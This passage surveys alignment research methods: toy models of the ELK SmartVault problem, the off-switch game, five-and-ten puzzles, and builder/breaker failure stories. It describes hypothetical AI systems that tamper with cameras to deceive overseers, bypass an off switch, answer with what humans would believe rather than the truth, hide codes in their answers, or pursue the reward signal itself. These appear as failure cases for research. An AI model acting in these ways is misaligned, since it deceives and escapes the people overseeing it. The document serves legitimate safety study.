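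2. A second model, trained to imitate human ratings, rates how good the predicted footage looks.
3. The AI searches through many sequences of actions and carries out one with a high rating.

The best sequences may be too complicated for people to follow, so people have to judge them by the footage. A sequence that replaces the diamond with a fake, or makes the camera show a diamond that isn't there, can then look as good as one that stops a thief. But to predict the footage correctly, the predictor must in some sense have worked out that the camera would stop showing the real room. Christiano and colleagues want to train it to use that information to answer "Is the diamond still there?", and they look for ways that each of a series of training methods could fail. They chose a question about a physical fact so that nobody has to settle what the AI is "trying" to do or whether it is "lying".

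The owner could install more cameras and have them watch one another. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but not enough, because a sufficiently capable AI might fool all the cameras. They would also prefer not to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

Xu reduces a vault with two cameras to two lines of logic:

x = d OR hx
y = d OR hy

Here d means that the diamond is there, and hx and hy mean that someone has hacked camera x or camera y. Each camera shows a diamond if there is one or if someone has hacked that camera. This world has only eight possible states:

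| Diamond there (d) | x hacked (hx) | y hacked (hy) | x shows diamond | y shows diamond | x AND y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No | No | No |
| No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes (wrong)** |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

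The right answer to the owner's question is d. Someone who trusts the cameras whenever they agree is using "x AND y", which is right in seven states and wrong when the diamond is gone and both cameras are hacked. If each camera were hacked by accident one time in a hundred, independently of the other, both would be hacked once in 10,000. But the SmartVault's AI searches for plans that look good on camera, so if it can't find a way to protect the diamond, it may find a plan that leads to that state.

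Xu also asks whether "d AND NOT hx AND NOT hy" would be acceptable. This answer is never "yes" when the diamond is missing, but it is "no" in three states where the diamond is safe. An owner who wants to reject any plan involving tampering might prefer it, although it answers a question the owner didn't ask.

Rewriting the formulas is a way to apply Xu's question about two models of the same situation. Let u mean that the diamond is gone. Then

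x = NOT (u AND NOT hx)
y = NOT (u AND NOT hy)

These formulas describe the same vault. Suppose a method looks for the diamond by finding the variable that affects both cameras. It finds d in the first version and u in the second, so its answers are opposites. The method can't be right, because its answer depends on the notation.

Now suppose that a single hack, h, fools both cameras:

x = d OR h
y = d OR h

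Swapping d and h leaves the formulas unchanged, so nothing in this toy world distinguishes a diamond from a deception. No method can succeed here, so Xu asks what structure is missing.

Another of Xu's variations suggests an answer. It allows for the possibility that something is blocking a camera, which we can write as ox for camera x:

x = (d AND NOT ox) OR h

If the owner covers the lens, a real diamond disappears from the picture but a fake one stays. However, a better hack could make the picture go dark whenever the lens is covered. The formula would then be

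x = (d OR h) AND NOT ox

and d and h would be interchangeable again. To tell a diamond from a deception, the owner therefore needs something that affects them differently.

### The off-switch game

Toy worlds can also test claims about how an agent would behave. A robot with almost any goal seems to have a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the goal while switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for conditions under which a robot would leave the switch alone.

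The robot is trying to do what is best for a person, but it isn't sure whether the one action it is considering would benefit them. It can act at once, which bypasses the off switch, or switch itself off. It can also defer by proposing the action and letting the person either allow it or press the switch.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with a probability of 0.6, and −20 with a probability of 0.4. Switching off is worth 0, and acting at once is worth

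0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

If the person always makes the right choice, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person allows the good action and stops the bad one. The robot therefore does best by leaving the off switch working, even without a rule that it must obey.

If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 20 = 6 − 14e

This is better than switching off as long as e is below 3/7, or about 43%. When e is 50%, the person's decision is no better than a coin toss, and deferring is worth −1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues emphasize that a person's decision to press the switch is evidence that the action is bad, while a lightning strike that shuts the robot down is not.

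The robot's confidence also matters:

| Chance that the action is good | Act | Switch off | Defer | Deferring is best if e is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 6 − 14e | below 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0 | 9 − 11e | below 18% |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 − 10e | never, though it ties with acting if e is 0 |

A robot that is certain an action is good will bypass anyone who might make a mistake. This isn't always a fault. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

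*The Off-Switch Game* proves that a robot never does worse by deferring to a perfectly rational person than by choosing an alternative, and does strictly better if it thinks its proposed action could be either good or bad. For people who make mistakes, the paper uses a model in which mistakes are rarer when more is at stake, which is more realistic than a fixed error rate. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs the robot may have and any pattern of human mistakes, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

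A designer might try to make the robot safer by making it more uncertain than the evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that this strengthens its reason to defer but makes it less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from. They also point out that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information in this game. A robot that could learn about people's preferences in other ways might disable the switch, gather the information, and then decide for itself.

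### When the human knows less than the AI

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but still assumes that the person is rational and shares the robot's goal.

In one of their examples, a user asks an AI assistant to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the assistant doesn't. The assistant has a program that can do the job, and knows whether it is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. The user doesn't know which it is. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

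| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes a computer that runs version 1.0, while legacy code fails harmlessly on version 2.0. Not running the code is worth 0.

Suppose the assistant always asks first. A user with version 1.0 should say no, because the average payoff of saying yes is (3 − 5)/2 = −1. A user with version 2.0 should say yes, because the average is (−1 + 5)/2 = 2. Over all four combinations, the expected payoff is

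(0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1

Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user answers as before, and the expected payoff is

(3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75

This is the best they can do, so an assistant that serves the user perfectly will sometimes bypass the off switch, even though the user always chooses rationally.

One might expect the assistant to defer more if the user knew more. Garber and colleagues show that this can fail too, using three equally likely versions and two kinds of code, A and B, which are also equally likely:

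| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the assistant to ask every time. The user says yes only if the digit is 2, and the expected payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1. If the user can see the whole number, the best plan is for the assistant to run code A without asking and ask only about code B. The user then says no with version 1.0 and yes otherwise, and the expected payoff is

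(1 − 2 + 3 + 0 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3

Asking every time would be worth only 7/6. With the user's extra knowledge, the assistant can avoid the −5 and still run the code in every other case, but only if it asks less often.

When the assistant asks only about code B, the user can also infer from the question which code the assistant has. Garber and colleagues show that the result doesn't depend on this clue, since the assistant still asks less often if the user ignores it.

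A simple remedy is for the assistant to tell the user what it knows. In the first example, the word "legacy" or "modern" would be enough. The assistant could then always ask, and the expected payoff would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that can communicate everything it has observed never loses anything by deferring. But if it can send only a limited number of messages, allowing it one more can make it defer less. In some of the games they construct, it goes from always deferring to almost never deferring.

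In these games, the assistant bypasses the switch only when this raises the user's expected payoff. Garber and colleagues note that people might still object because the payoffs in a model may leave out some of what they care about. For example, a user might value control over the computer, but the payoff table doesn't include it. Garber and colleagues also leave open whether examples like theirs are common in practice, and they keep several convenient assumptions, such as that asking carries no penalty and that the game lasts only one round.

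### Taking $5 instead of $10

In the five-and-ten problem, which Demski and Garrabrant explain in detail, an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about getting more money. It knows exactly how the world works, including its own source code. It should obviously take the $10, but an agent following apparently sensible rules can prove that it should take the $5.

The agent spends a long time looking for a proof of the form "if I take the $5, I get x dollars, and if I take the $10, I get y dollars". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

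Two facts about logic cause the trouble. In ordinary mathematical logic, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false, so "if 2 + 2 = 5, then I am the king of France" is true. The other is Löb's theorem. It says that if you can prove "a proof of P would make P true", you can prove P itself. Now let P be "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0":

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. If the agent searches for long enough, it will find the proof and take the $5.
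2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent takes the $5 and gets $5.
3. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
4. So a proof of P would make P true. The agent can prove this from its own source code.
5. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove P.
6. It finds the proof and takes the $5.

Everything the agent has proved is true. Its mistake is in its decision rule, which treats "if I take the $10, I get $0" as a prediction of what would happen if it took the $10. *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars*, a post on LessWrong, restates part of the rule as "if I can prove I will take $5, then I'll take $5", which is clearly a bad reason to take it.

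Changing the program so that it no longer takes the $10 only by default doesn't reliably fix the problem. An agent that treats both bills alike and looks for the shortest proofs first does take the $10, since it is easy to prove that doing so yields $10. But *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, by Vladimir Slepnev, shows that this can fail if the world performs a long calculation before paying out the $10. The proof that taking the $10 yields $10 must include that calculation, which makes it longer, while the misleading proof can leave it out and stay about the same length. An agent that looks at short proofs first could then find the misleading one.

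Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, traces the problem to comparing actions. An agent avoids the problem if it only wants at least $7 and acts only on a proof that its action will achieve this. To take the $5, it would have to prove "if I take the $5, I get at least $7", and taking the $5 would make that false. Some more ambitious agents remain vulnerable. For example, an agent that plans to take the $10 unless it can prove that another action is better can still prove that taking the $5 is better, and then take it.

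A standard repair is for the agent to "play chicken with the universe". Before doing anything else, it checks whether it can prove that it won't take some action, and if so, it takes that action immediately. As long as its logic proves only true statements, it can never find such a proof, so it can't use one to dismiss the $10. Benson-Tilsen (2014) proves in *UDT with known search order* that, for one simple class of agents, this is essentially the only search strategy that guarantees the best result. Benson-Tilsen still finds it unsatisfactory, because the agent deliberately sabotages its knowledge of itself and might remove the rule if it could edit its own code.

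The repair also fails in another toy world. *Troll Bridge*, which presents results by Sam Eisenstat, describes an agent that gets +10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying where it is. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as an inconsistency in its logic, a troll will blow up the bridge, giving the agent −10. Suppose the agent proves that crossing leads to −10 but crosses anyway. It would do this only if it had also proved that crossing leads to something better. Its logic would then be inconsistent, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing leads to −10, so it refuses to cross.

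Refusing to cross may be reasonable for an agent that acts only on proofs, since it can't prove that its own logic is consistent. But a similar argument keeps an agent that weighs probabilities from crossing, even if the explosion would lower its score by only a millionth of a point. An agent that learns from experience could cross safely for a long time, then find the argument one day and stop crossing.

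One reader of *Troll Bridge* thought the agent's reasoning was sane, because the agent shouldn't cross if crossing is a sign that its logic is broken. The reply compares this to a chess player rejecting a move by thinking "only a fool would play this, and a fool would lose from here". The player has to work out where the move leads before deciding whether it is foolish.

An agent can still run into these puzzles if it is less certain of what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that always takes the left path and could take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It predicts that going right would be a disaster, because it would be malfunctioning at the time, so it keeps going left without considering where the right path leads.

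If the agent occasionally tries each action at random, it can learn from experience, but this can also mislead it. Suppose someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can see what kind of person they are. A single random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer couldn't have predicted it, but someone with a policy of stealing wouldn't get the job. The results of the random theft are therefore a poor guide to the results of the policy.

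People have no trouble taking the $10, so they must have some workable way of thinking about actions they won't take, but nobody has managed to state it precisely. Demski and Garrabrant are concerned with this gap, not with whether future machines will choose the smaller bill. The toy world is useful because it removes every other difficulty. The agent knows all the relevant facts and the right choice is obvious, yet a standard way of formalizing "what would happen if I did this" still fails.

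### Do toy worlds leave out what matters?

A toy world omits most of reality, and the omitted details may determine the answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their game to the prisoner's dilemma, a simple model that stands in for many complicated situations, and expect its main lesson to hold more generally. Yet the assistant in the file-deletion game sometimes bypasses the switch, even though it too is uncertain and serves a rational user. One toy world can refute a general claim, as this one does, but supporting such a claim is much harder because someone also has to argue that the omitted details wouldn't change the result.

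In *My research methodology*, Paul Christiano describes testing alignment methods on imaginary AI systems that think in very simple ways, such as simulating physics or drawing logical conclusions from a list of axioms. Critics object that neural networks don't learn anything so tidy. Christiano agrees, but he expects powerful models to take many steps that resemble these, so he doubts that a method that fails on simple cognition will work on complex cognition. If a method works on simple cognition, the researcher can then test it on more complicated cases.

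Christiano and colleagues make the same argument about the SmartVault. They assume that its predictor uses a Bayes net, a diagram of variables with probabilities for how each depends on others. They acknowledge that a real predictor would be messier and might use shortcuts or different models for different situations. But they want a training method that works in the worst case, which means it must work for any predictor that could exist, however unlikely. They also see no reason why reasoning with a Bayes net would force an AI to answer dishonestly, and they doubt that messiness would make honesty easier to achieve.

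This is a good reply if the goal is a method that works on every possible system. It is less convincing against a method designed for the networks people actually build, because such a method might depend on some regularity that the toy world lacks. Christiano hasn't seen any alignment method that relies on complexity itself, but grants that a bigger, messier model is more likely to have some part with a given desirable property, such as a neuron that people can easily understand. Such a model is less likely to have that property in every part. A lie detector that needs to find only one clear record of where the diamond is could therefore work better on a large network than on a toy one, while a method that has to check every part for deception would probably do worse.

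When a toy failure seems to depend on an unrealistic detail, Christiano recommends explicitly stating the assumption that would rule it out, such as a feature the toy world is missing. In the vault where one hack fools both cameras, the assumption might be that the hack can't imitate a covered lens, which an engineer can test on a real camera.

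## Alternating between proposals and stories of how they fail

In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano describes how he alternates between proposing a way to train an AI and telling a failure story, a concrete and plausible account of how the proposal could go wrong. One step in this procedure is to state an assumption that rules out an unrealistic failure.

The outcome he most wants to avoid is an AI that strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it, which he calls egregious misalignment. The procedure goes roughly like this:

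1. Propose a training method, which can be vague at first.
2. Tell a story in which the method produces an egregiously misaligned AI, or in which it can't compete with ordinary training.
3. Add detail to the story until it either holds together or contradicts itself or something known about the world.
4. If the story holds, repair the method or replace it. If the story collapses, look for another one, and make the method more specific so that its failures are easier to find.

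The procedure can succeed in two ways. Christiano may arrive at a precise method for which he can't tell any failure story, in which case someone should implement it and see how it works. Or he may combine the failure stories into a general account of why alignment could be impossible, which would at least show what extra assumptions alignment needs. He put the chance of the first outcome at 25–50%.

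He expects to work quickly this way, because one story is enough to reject a method, and telling a story is easier than predicting how the method would behave in practice. One reader replied that this speeds up only the rejections. To accept a method, someone has to be confident that no plausible failure story exists, and that may require understanding the method's behavior.

### A story that contradicted itself

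In Christiano's examples, each proposal responds to the failure of the one before. Having people rate predicted camera footage, as in the SmartVault, fails because a plan can produce convincing fake footage. The next proposal gives the raters AI assistants that point out consequences they have missed. But the predictor may have found its model of the world through an enormous search that nobody can divide into pieces for the assistants to redo, in which case the assistants can't tell what is happening off camera either.

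The proposal after that is imitative generalization. Instead of letting a network form its own model and then questioning it, developers search for a model that people can understand and use to make the predictions themselves. Beth Barnes explains the idea with photos of dogs in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. Suppose that all the huskies in the training photos are standing on snow, but some in the new photos are on grass. A network may learn that a photo with a lot of white at the bottom shows a husky, because this works perfectly on the training photos. Imitative generalization searches for written instructions with the highest score:

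score = log(how plausible people find the instructions) + sum of log(probability that people following them give each photo its correct label)

"A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is a photo with a lot of white at the bottom" fit the training photos equally well. If people find the first instruction 1,000 times as plausible, it scores about 10 bits better, and people who follow it will also recognize a husky on grass. Barnes calls this approach a research proposal more than an algorithm, partly because nobody knows how to express everything a network can learn in a form people understand.

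For the vault, the developers would search for a description of the world that lets people predict the footage, and hope that it also reveals whether the diamond is there. Christiano's failure story goes as follows:

1. The AI predicts the world by simulating it at the level of atoms.
2. The footage exists as bits on a computer, and it is easy to read those bits off the simulated atoms.
3. Any description that lets people predict the footage must therefore include all the facts about the atoms.
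4. A further statement about which atoms make up the diamond lowers the description's plausibility without improving the predictions, so the search leaves it out.

Suppose people give this further statement a probability of 1/8. Including it would lower the first part of the score by 3 bits and add nothing to the second, so people would end up with a description that predicts the footage perfectly but doesn't tell them where the diamond is.

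When Christiano examined the story more closely, he found that it was inconsistent. The simulation has to include the computer running it, but a computer can't simulate itself in that much detail because it needs many atoms to keep track of each one.

This saved imitative generalization only briefly, because the same failure could occur without a model of atoms. It requires only a model whose parts don't match any human concepts, and an easy way to get from those parts to the footage. An AI that reasons roughly about most of the world could still have such a model, either because the model works at a lower level than people are used to or because it is simple but alien. Again, nothing would lead the search to include a statement about the diamond. Christiano concluded that this could probably happen, and went back to improving or replacing the method.

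The rebuilt story is more plausible than the original but also vaguer. It includes the possibility that the model is alien but doesn't describe an alien model, so it is harder to check for the kind of contradiction that ruled out the first version. Christiano accepts that stories tend to get stranger as they become more concrete, and he rejects a story only if it contradicts itself or a clear assumption about reality.

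### When a story is strong enough to act on

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, liked the method but asked in the comments how to tell when a failure story is convincing enough to go back to looking for algorithms. Shah's example was iterated amplification, a version of the AI-assistant proposal in which people and assistants divide a hard question into easier ones. By about 2016, people had already pointed out that it would struggle to translate between two languages if the people involved knew only one of them. Shah thought Christiano's later failure story about assistants was mostly a clearer, more general version of the same objection, and asked what had changed.

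Christiano answered that he treats a story as "plausible until proven implausible", so he sets a low bar for plausibility. He also said that there had probably always been stories of how iterated amplification could fail. Until mid-2017 he thought it might work without too many big changes, but by early 2018 he believed it needed fundamentally new ingredients. He saw no clear line between changing an algorithm a lot and replacing it with a new one.

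So a low bar didn't determine when he should give up on a method. He kept working on one with a known failure story because he hoped to repair it, and the story only showed him what was left to repair. He had to judge whether to continue by how large the repair looked.

Another reader asked what counts as plausible, since a loose standard would require protection against anything physically possible. Christiano didn't think anyone had to draw a firm line. The most plausible remaining story of failure can become less plausible over time, until it is obviously not worth worrying about. After years without a good story, a researcher can ask why failure seems impossible and try to turn the reasons into an argument.

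### Xu's four modes

Mark Xu worked out a more detailed version of this procedure in conversations with Christiano. It has four modes, which the vault with two cameras can illustrate:

1. **Decide what should happen in real situations.** The vault's AI should report that the diamond is missing even if every camera shows it.
2. **Carry this over to simple cases.** In the logical model of the vault, the right answer is *d*, the variable for the diamond's presence.
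3. **State a general algorithm that gets the simple cases right.** It can't have a separate rule for each case. One candidate is to trust the cameras whenever they agree.
4. **Find a case where the algorithm does something unwanted.** This one fails when someone has hacked both cameras.

In the first two modes, researchers describe what success would look like, which Christiano leaves mostly implicit in his short version. Without these modes, two researchers could agree about what an algorithm does but disagree about whether it has failed.

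Xu moves between the modes constantly and would start to worry after spending more than about three days on one of them. Trying a few quick "potshot" algorithms on the real problem before working through simple cases is also worthwhile. The problem may be easy, and if it isn't, the failures show where the difficulty lies.

An algorithm can also pass every simple case for an uninteresting reason. For example, it might always choose the shortest description that fits the data, and that description might happen to be right in all the cases so far. Its success is then weak evidence about the rest of its design. Xu therefore asks whether all the cases share some property that the algorithm depends on, and whether real cases have it too.

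### The reporter that predicts what people believe

Christiano and colleagues present the method as a game between a Builder and a Breaker. The Builder proposes a training method, and the Breaker describes a situation in which it might fail. The Builder then says what the training should produce in that situation, and the Breaker describes something bad that it could produce instead. The Builder can argue that the situation is impossible or inconsistent, but not that it is unlikely, because Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case.

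The goal of this game is to get honest answers from the SmartVault's predictor. To win a round, the Breaker has to argue that the model understands a question and gives a clearly wrong answer despite knowing the right one.

The Builder first proposes attaching a "reporter" to the predictor. The reporter can access the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions about them. People train it on situations simple enough that they are sure of the answers, and hope it will also answer honestly in harder ones.

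The Breaker points out that two very different reporters would do equally well in training. A direct translator finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage, and gives that as its answer. Asked whether the diamond is still there, they would answer as follows:

| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
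|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in plain view | Yes | Yes |
| A robber visibly takes it | No | No |
| A robber replaces it with a perfect fake | No | **Yes** |

The training data contain only situations like the first two, so they can't favor the direct translator over the human simulator. If people sometimes mislabel situations, the data favor the human simulator, because it predicts their mistakes.

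The Builder next proposes training on situations that fool people. A trusted human operates the vault, tries to deceive other humans who are watching, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera has 100 software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and uses number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that imitates this observer gives the wrong answer, so training penalizes it.

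But the reporter could imitate a better observer who checks all 100 vulnerabilities. It would catch every trick a human operator could invent, but it would still miss an attack based on physics no human knows, such as a way to corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless. The SmartVault's AI might find such an attack, and a direct translator would report it.

Better data alone didn't seem to be enough, so the Builder tries to favor the direct translator by looking at how the reporter gets its answers. The predictor calculates the footage last. A human simulator needs the footage but a direct translator doesn't, so the Builder could penalize reporters for using late calculations.

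Here the Breaker imagines a robber who tampers with the camera before deciding whether to take the diamond, and will take it only if nobody can find out. Once the tampering succeeds, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though it could still be stolen. A reporter under pressure to answer early can save time by answering "yes" at that point.

These counterexamples show only that training could produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find, but the possibility is enough for them to reject the method. Some counterexamples are weaker than others. One proposal penalizes reporters for using too much computation, on the theory that looking up an answer takes less work than simulating a person. It fails if the simulation takes little enough computation, but Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that a clever set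 of questions would make the simulation computationally demanding, and they left this open for further research.

### The prize contest

The Alignment Research Center, which published the report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), then invited the public to play the Builder. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for an entry that handled every counterexample described so far and so forced the Breaker to come up with a new one, even if the entry didn't solve the problem. A promising idea that the center hadn't considered could win up to $50,000. Entrants also got advice about the Breaker's favorite strategy, which is to imagine a model that does exactly what its training rewards.

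*ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the Alignment Research Center evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. By the end of the contest, according to the center's *ELK prize results*, it had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000. In Metaculus' *Will an Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize of $50,000 be awarded?* (2022), 25 forecasters had given such a prize a 31% chance.

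The most common winning idea, which took several rounds to defeat, was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because a human simulator gives the same answers whether the diamond is real or a perfect fake. But a reporter could vary its answers at random, so entrants suggested rewarding answers that help a second AI, for example to guess the predictor's internal state.

The reporter could then hide a code in its choice of words. The center gave only honorable mentions to proposals that this could defeat. Better versions removed this freedom by restricting the form of the answers and requiring them to be consistent with one another. A reporter might still hide information in its answers to questions that the footage doesn't settle, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. One could avoid such irrelevant questions, but when tampering is possible, the footage also doesn't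 settle whether anyone has tampered with the camera. The reporter could use its answer to that question as part of the code. The center considered it a substantial new assumption that a reporter could do this, and it awarded prizes to the proposals that forced it to make that assumption.

Before the contest, the center had written that it had explored only a small fraction of a large space of possible methods. Afterward, it found that most submissions explored approaches it had already considered, and it said it had underestimated how much they would converge. This convergence is only weak evidence that there are fewer good ideas than the center had hoped, because the entrants all worked from the same report and list of counterexamples, which probably pushed them in similar directions.

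The prizes show only that a proposal survived the known counterexamples. The Alignment Research Center itself proposed the problem, played the Breaker and judged the results, and it acknowledges making many fuzzy judgment calls. It later published a paper on formalizing the presumption of independence, an open problem that had become central to its approach to ELK.

### Finding the words that block an argument

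Christiano and colleagues describe the builder/breaker game as a way to look for training methods. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski uses it to find which concepts need clarifying.

Demski thinks of this process as a cooperative game between a Builder and a Breaker. Both want a plan that avoids catastrophe, but they guard against different errors. The Breaker tries to keep them from accepting a bad plan, and the Builder tries to keep them from giving up on a good one. A helpful Breaker looks for counterexamples that rule out as many similar plans as possible.

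The Breaker's job is to describe possibilities, which outsiders can easily mistake for predictions. Someone who reads that an AI might seize control of its own reward signal may conclude that alignment researchers are sure it will. Demski argues that rewarding good behavior can't rule out an AI that wants the reward itself, just as the vault's training data can't rule out the human simulator. A plan that relied on AIs wanting reward would have a similar problem.

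The game also works with probabilities. Suppose the Builder's plan needs at least one of ten coins to land heads, and the Breaker objects that they could all land tails. The chance of this is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high if failure would be catastrophic. With a billion coins, the objection wouldn't matter. The players should also consider how many similar counterexamples there might be. If a plan can fail in 20 independent ways, each with a probability of 1%, it has about an 18% chance of failing.

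The Builder can also make a plan safer by giving several arguments for it. Suppose three arguments each use a different pair of three assumptions. If one assumption is false, the argument that doesn't use it still holds. Demski calls this a safety margin of 1, and warns that people can easily inflate such numbers by counting weak arguments.

Plans and objections start out informal and become more formal as the game goes on. If the Breaker can raise only a fiddly technical objection, this usually means the plan is plausible as far as it goes and the Builder should make it more precise. Christiano gives a precedent from cryptography, where researchers started with stories about how someone could learn something about a secret message and only gradually turned them into formal definitions of security. He also points out that a computer scientist who imagines a hard case for an algorithm on networks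 can list every point and connection in it, but nobody can describe a whole world completely, so a failure story always leaves something out.

While trying to make a plan more precise, the players may get stuck on an unclear word. Suppose the Builder proposes to inspect every new model and not release any that contains an optimizer. The Breaker describes a model that seems dangerous but may not contain one. They can't tell whether this is a counterexample until they agree on what an optimizer is, and a definition so broad that it counts bottle caps as optimizers won't help. Demski reports that "agent", "optimization", "values" and "beliefs" come up repeatedly in this way, and sees this as the reason to clarify them.

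Demski suggests the following exercise:

1. Play the game with the whole problem of AI risk until there is a vague but plausible plan.
2. List the terms that need a better definition before anyone can judge the plan or fill in its details.
3. Try to define them more technically, and note any further terms that cause trouble.

Researchers often choose a standard problem instead, such as reward hacking, but no existing plan fits all these problems together. So a solution to one may be useless for the plan people eventually adopt. *An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk*, a later guide for newcomers, recommends much the same exercise and notes that John Wentworth runs a similar one.

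This is a good way to find the application that Shimi wants every clarification to have, because the plan shows what the definition has to do. But the list of words also depends on who is playing. Alignment researchers already talk about agents and values, so they are likely to write plans that use these words and then find the words unclear. It would be a stronger sign that a concept matters if people who start with different vocabularies kept running into it. Demski doesn't want researchers to drop a concept just because the game hasn't led to it, and thinks it is fine to study one out of curiosity.

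### Turner's objection

Alex Turner objected in the comments that the game encourages researchers to keep treating speculative dangers as settled, until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space" and may lose touch with the real problem.

In Turner's example, a network first learns by imitating data, and developers then reward it for approaching diamonds but not other objects. The Breaker might say that the network could learn to care about the reward process instead of diamonds, and the players might conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning won't work. Turner conjectured that such a network wouldn't begin with a detailed model of its own training. If the first few rewards strengthened its concept of a diamond, a concern for the training process might never develop.

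Turner accepted that this argument could fail, but wanted to find out by experiment under what conditions the danger would arise, rather than design a complicated scheme to prevent it. For example, researchers could identify which concepts influence a network's decisions before reinforcement learning, then watch which ones the rewards strengthen. If they had to propose a final plan tomorrow, it would make sense to judge it by their current uncertainty, but while they are choosing what to study, they can still reduce that uncertainty.

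Demski replied that the Builder can answer the Breaker with this kind of argument or test a disputed assumption. The game is like a search that explores the most promising options first and returns to the others when it gets stuck. People play it badly if they treat every counterexample as decisive and never return to rejected plans.

This resolved part of the disagreement. Turner wrote a sample dialogue in which the Builder defends reinforcement learning and the Breaker asks about specific details, and agreed that such a conversation seemed productive. Turner had been criticizing the game as remembered from practice, not in its ideal form, and confirmed that the complaint was mostly about the neglect of experiments. Demski's defense is correct about the rules, but in the worst-case version the Builder can't reply that a danger is improbable, which makes the mistake easy. Christiano himself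 wants theory and experiments to proceed in parallel, and thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work would matter.

Demski still doubted that experiments could settle the matter, because highly capable systems may differ from current ones in ways that nobody can test yet. A large enough network might contain, by chance, the beginnings of both a part that cares about diamonds and a part that cares about the training process. Something in the training would then have to favor the right one.

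Turner expected the network to learn simple features first, so that it would already care about diamonds by the time it understood its training. Demski agreed that a measure of simplicity that reliably excluded models of the training process would basically solve the problem of deceptive AI, but said people had tried and failed to find one. Turner also thought Demski's argument proved too much, since it would apply to every way of scoring a network, even a perfect one. Demski thought developers will need to score what happens inside a network as well as its outputs, and that this could in principle remove the ambiguity.

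Later experiments, in which Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs about what a grader rewards, give some support to both Turner and Demski. Researchers can evidently measure how much a model's behavior depends on such beliefs, as Turner had hoped. The experiments don't test the conjecture about diamonds, however, because the researchers supplied the beliefs themselves. The effect was also much weaker in an early checkpoint of one model than in a later checkpoint. Someone who had tested only the early one would have badly underestimated the effect, the kind of error that worried Demski.

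## Which techniques researchers say produced results

Mark Xu credits the Game of Life case with helping the team's attempt to get honest answers from the SmartVault's predictor. He also credits the failures of the first training methods, one of which the team had hoped might work.

Xu warns against spending more than about three days in one mode and expects a researcher to have new examples or algorithms every few days or weeks. Xu doesn't count a feeling of understanding more as progress. Researchers can meet this standard without solving the problem they started with. In the Game of Life case, for example, the team learned what to aim for but didn't find a training method that achieves it.

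### How logical induction came about

Scott Garrabrant's *History of the Development of Logical Induction* describes the search for a way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It is more informative than most such accounts because it dates the failures as well as the successes.

Garrabrant's first proposal, from 2013, was to find probabilities that should add up to 1 but didn't, and shift them until they did. For example, if a claim had a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.5, the method would move both. Abram Demski thought the proposal was either wrong or equivalent to his own method, which Garrabrant now considers better. They tried to prove that the proposal worked, but abandoned the proposal after finding that a new observation could drastically lower a probability that it shouldn't have lowered.

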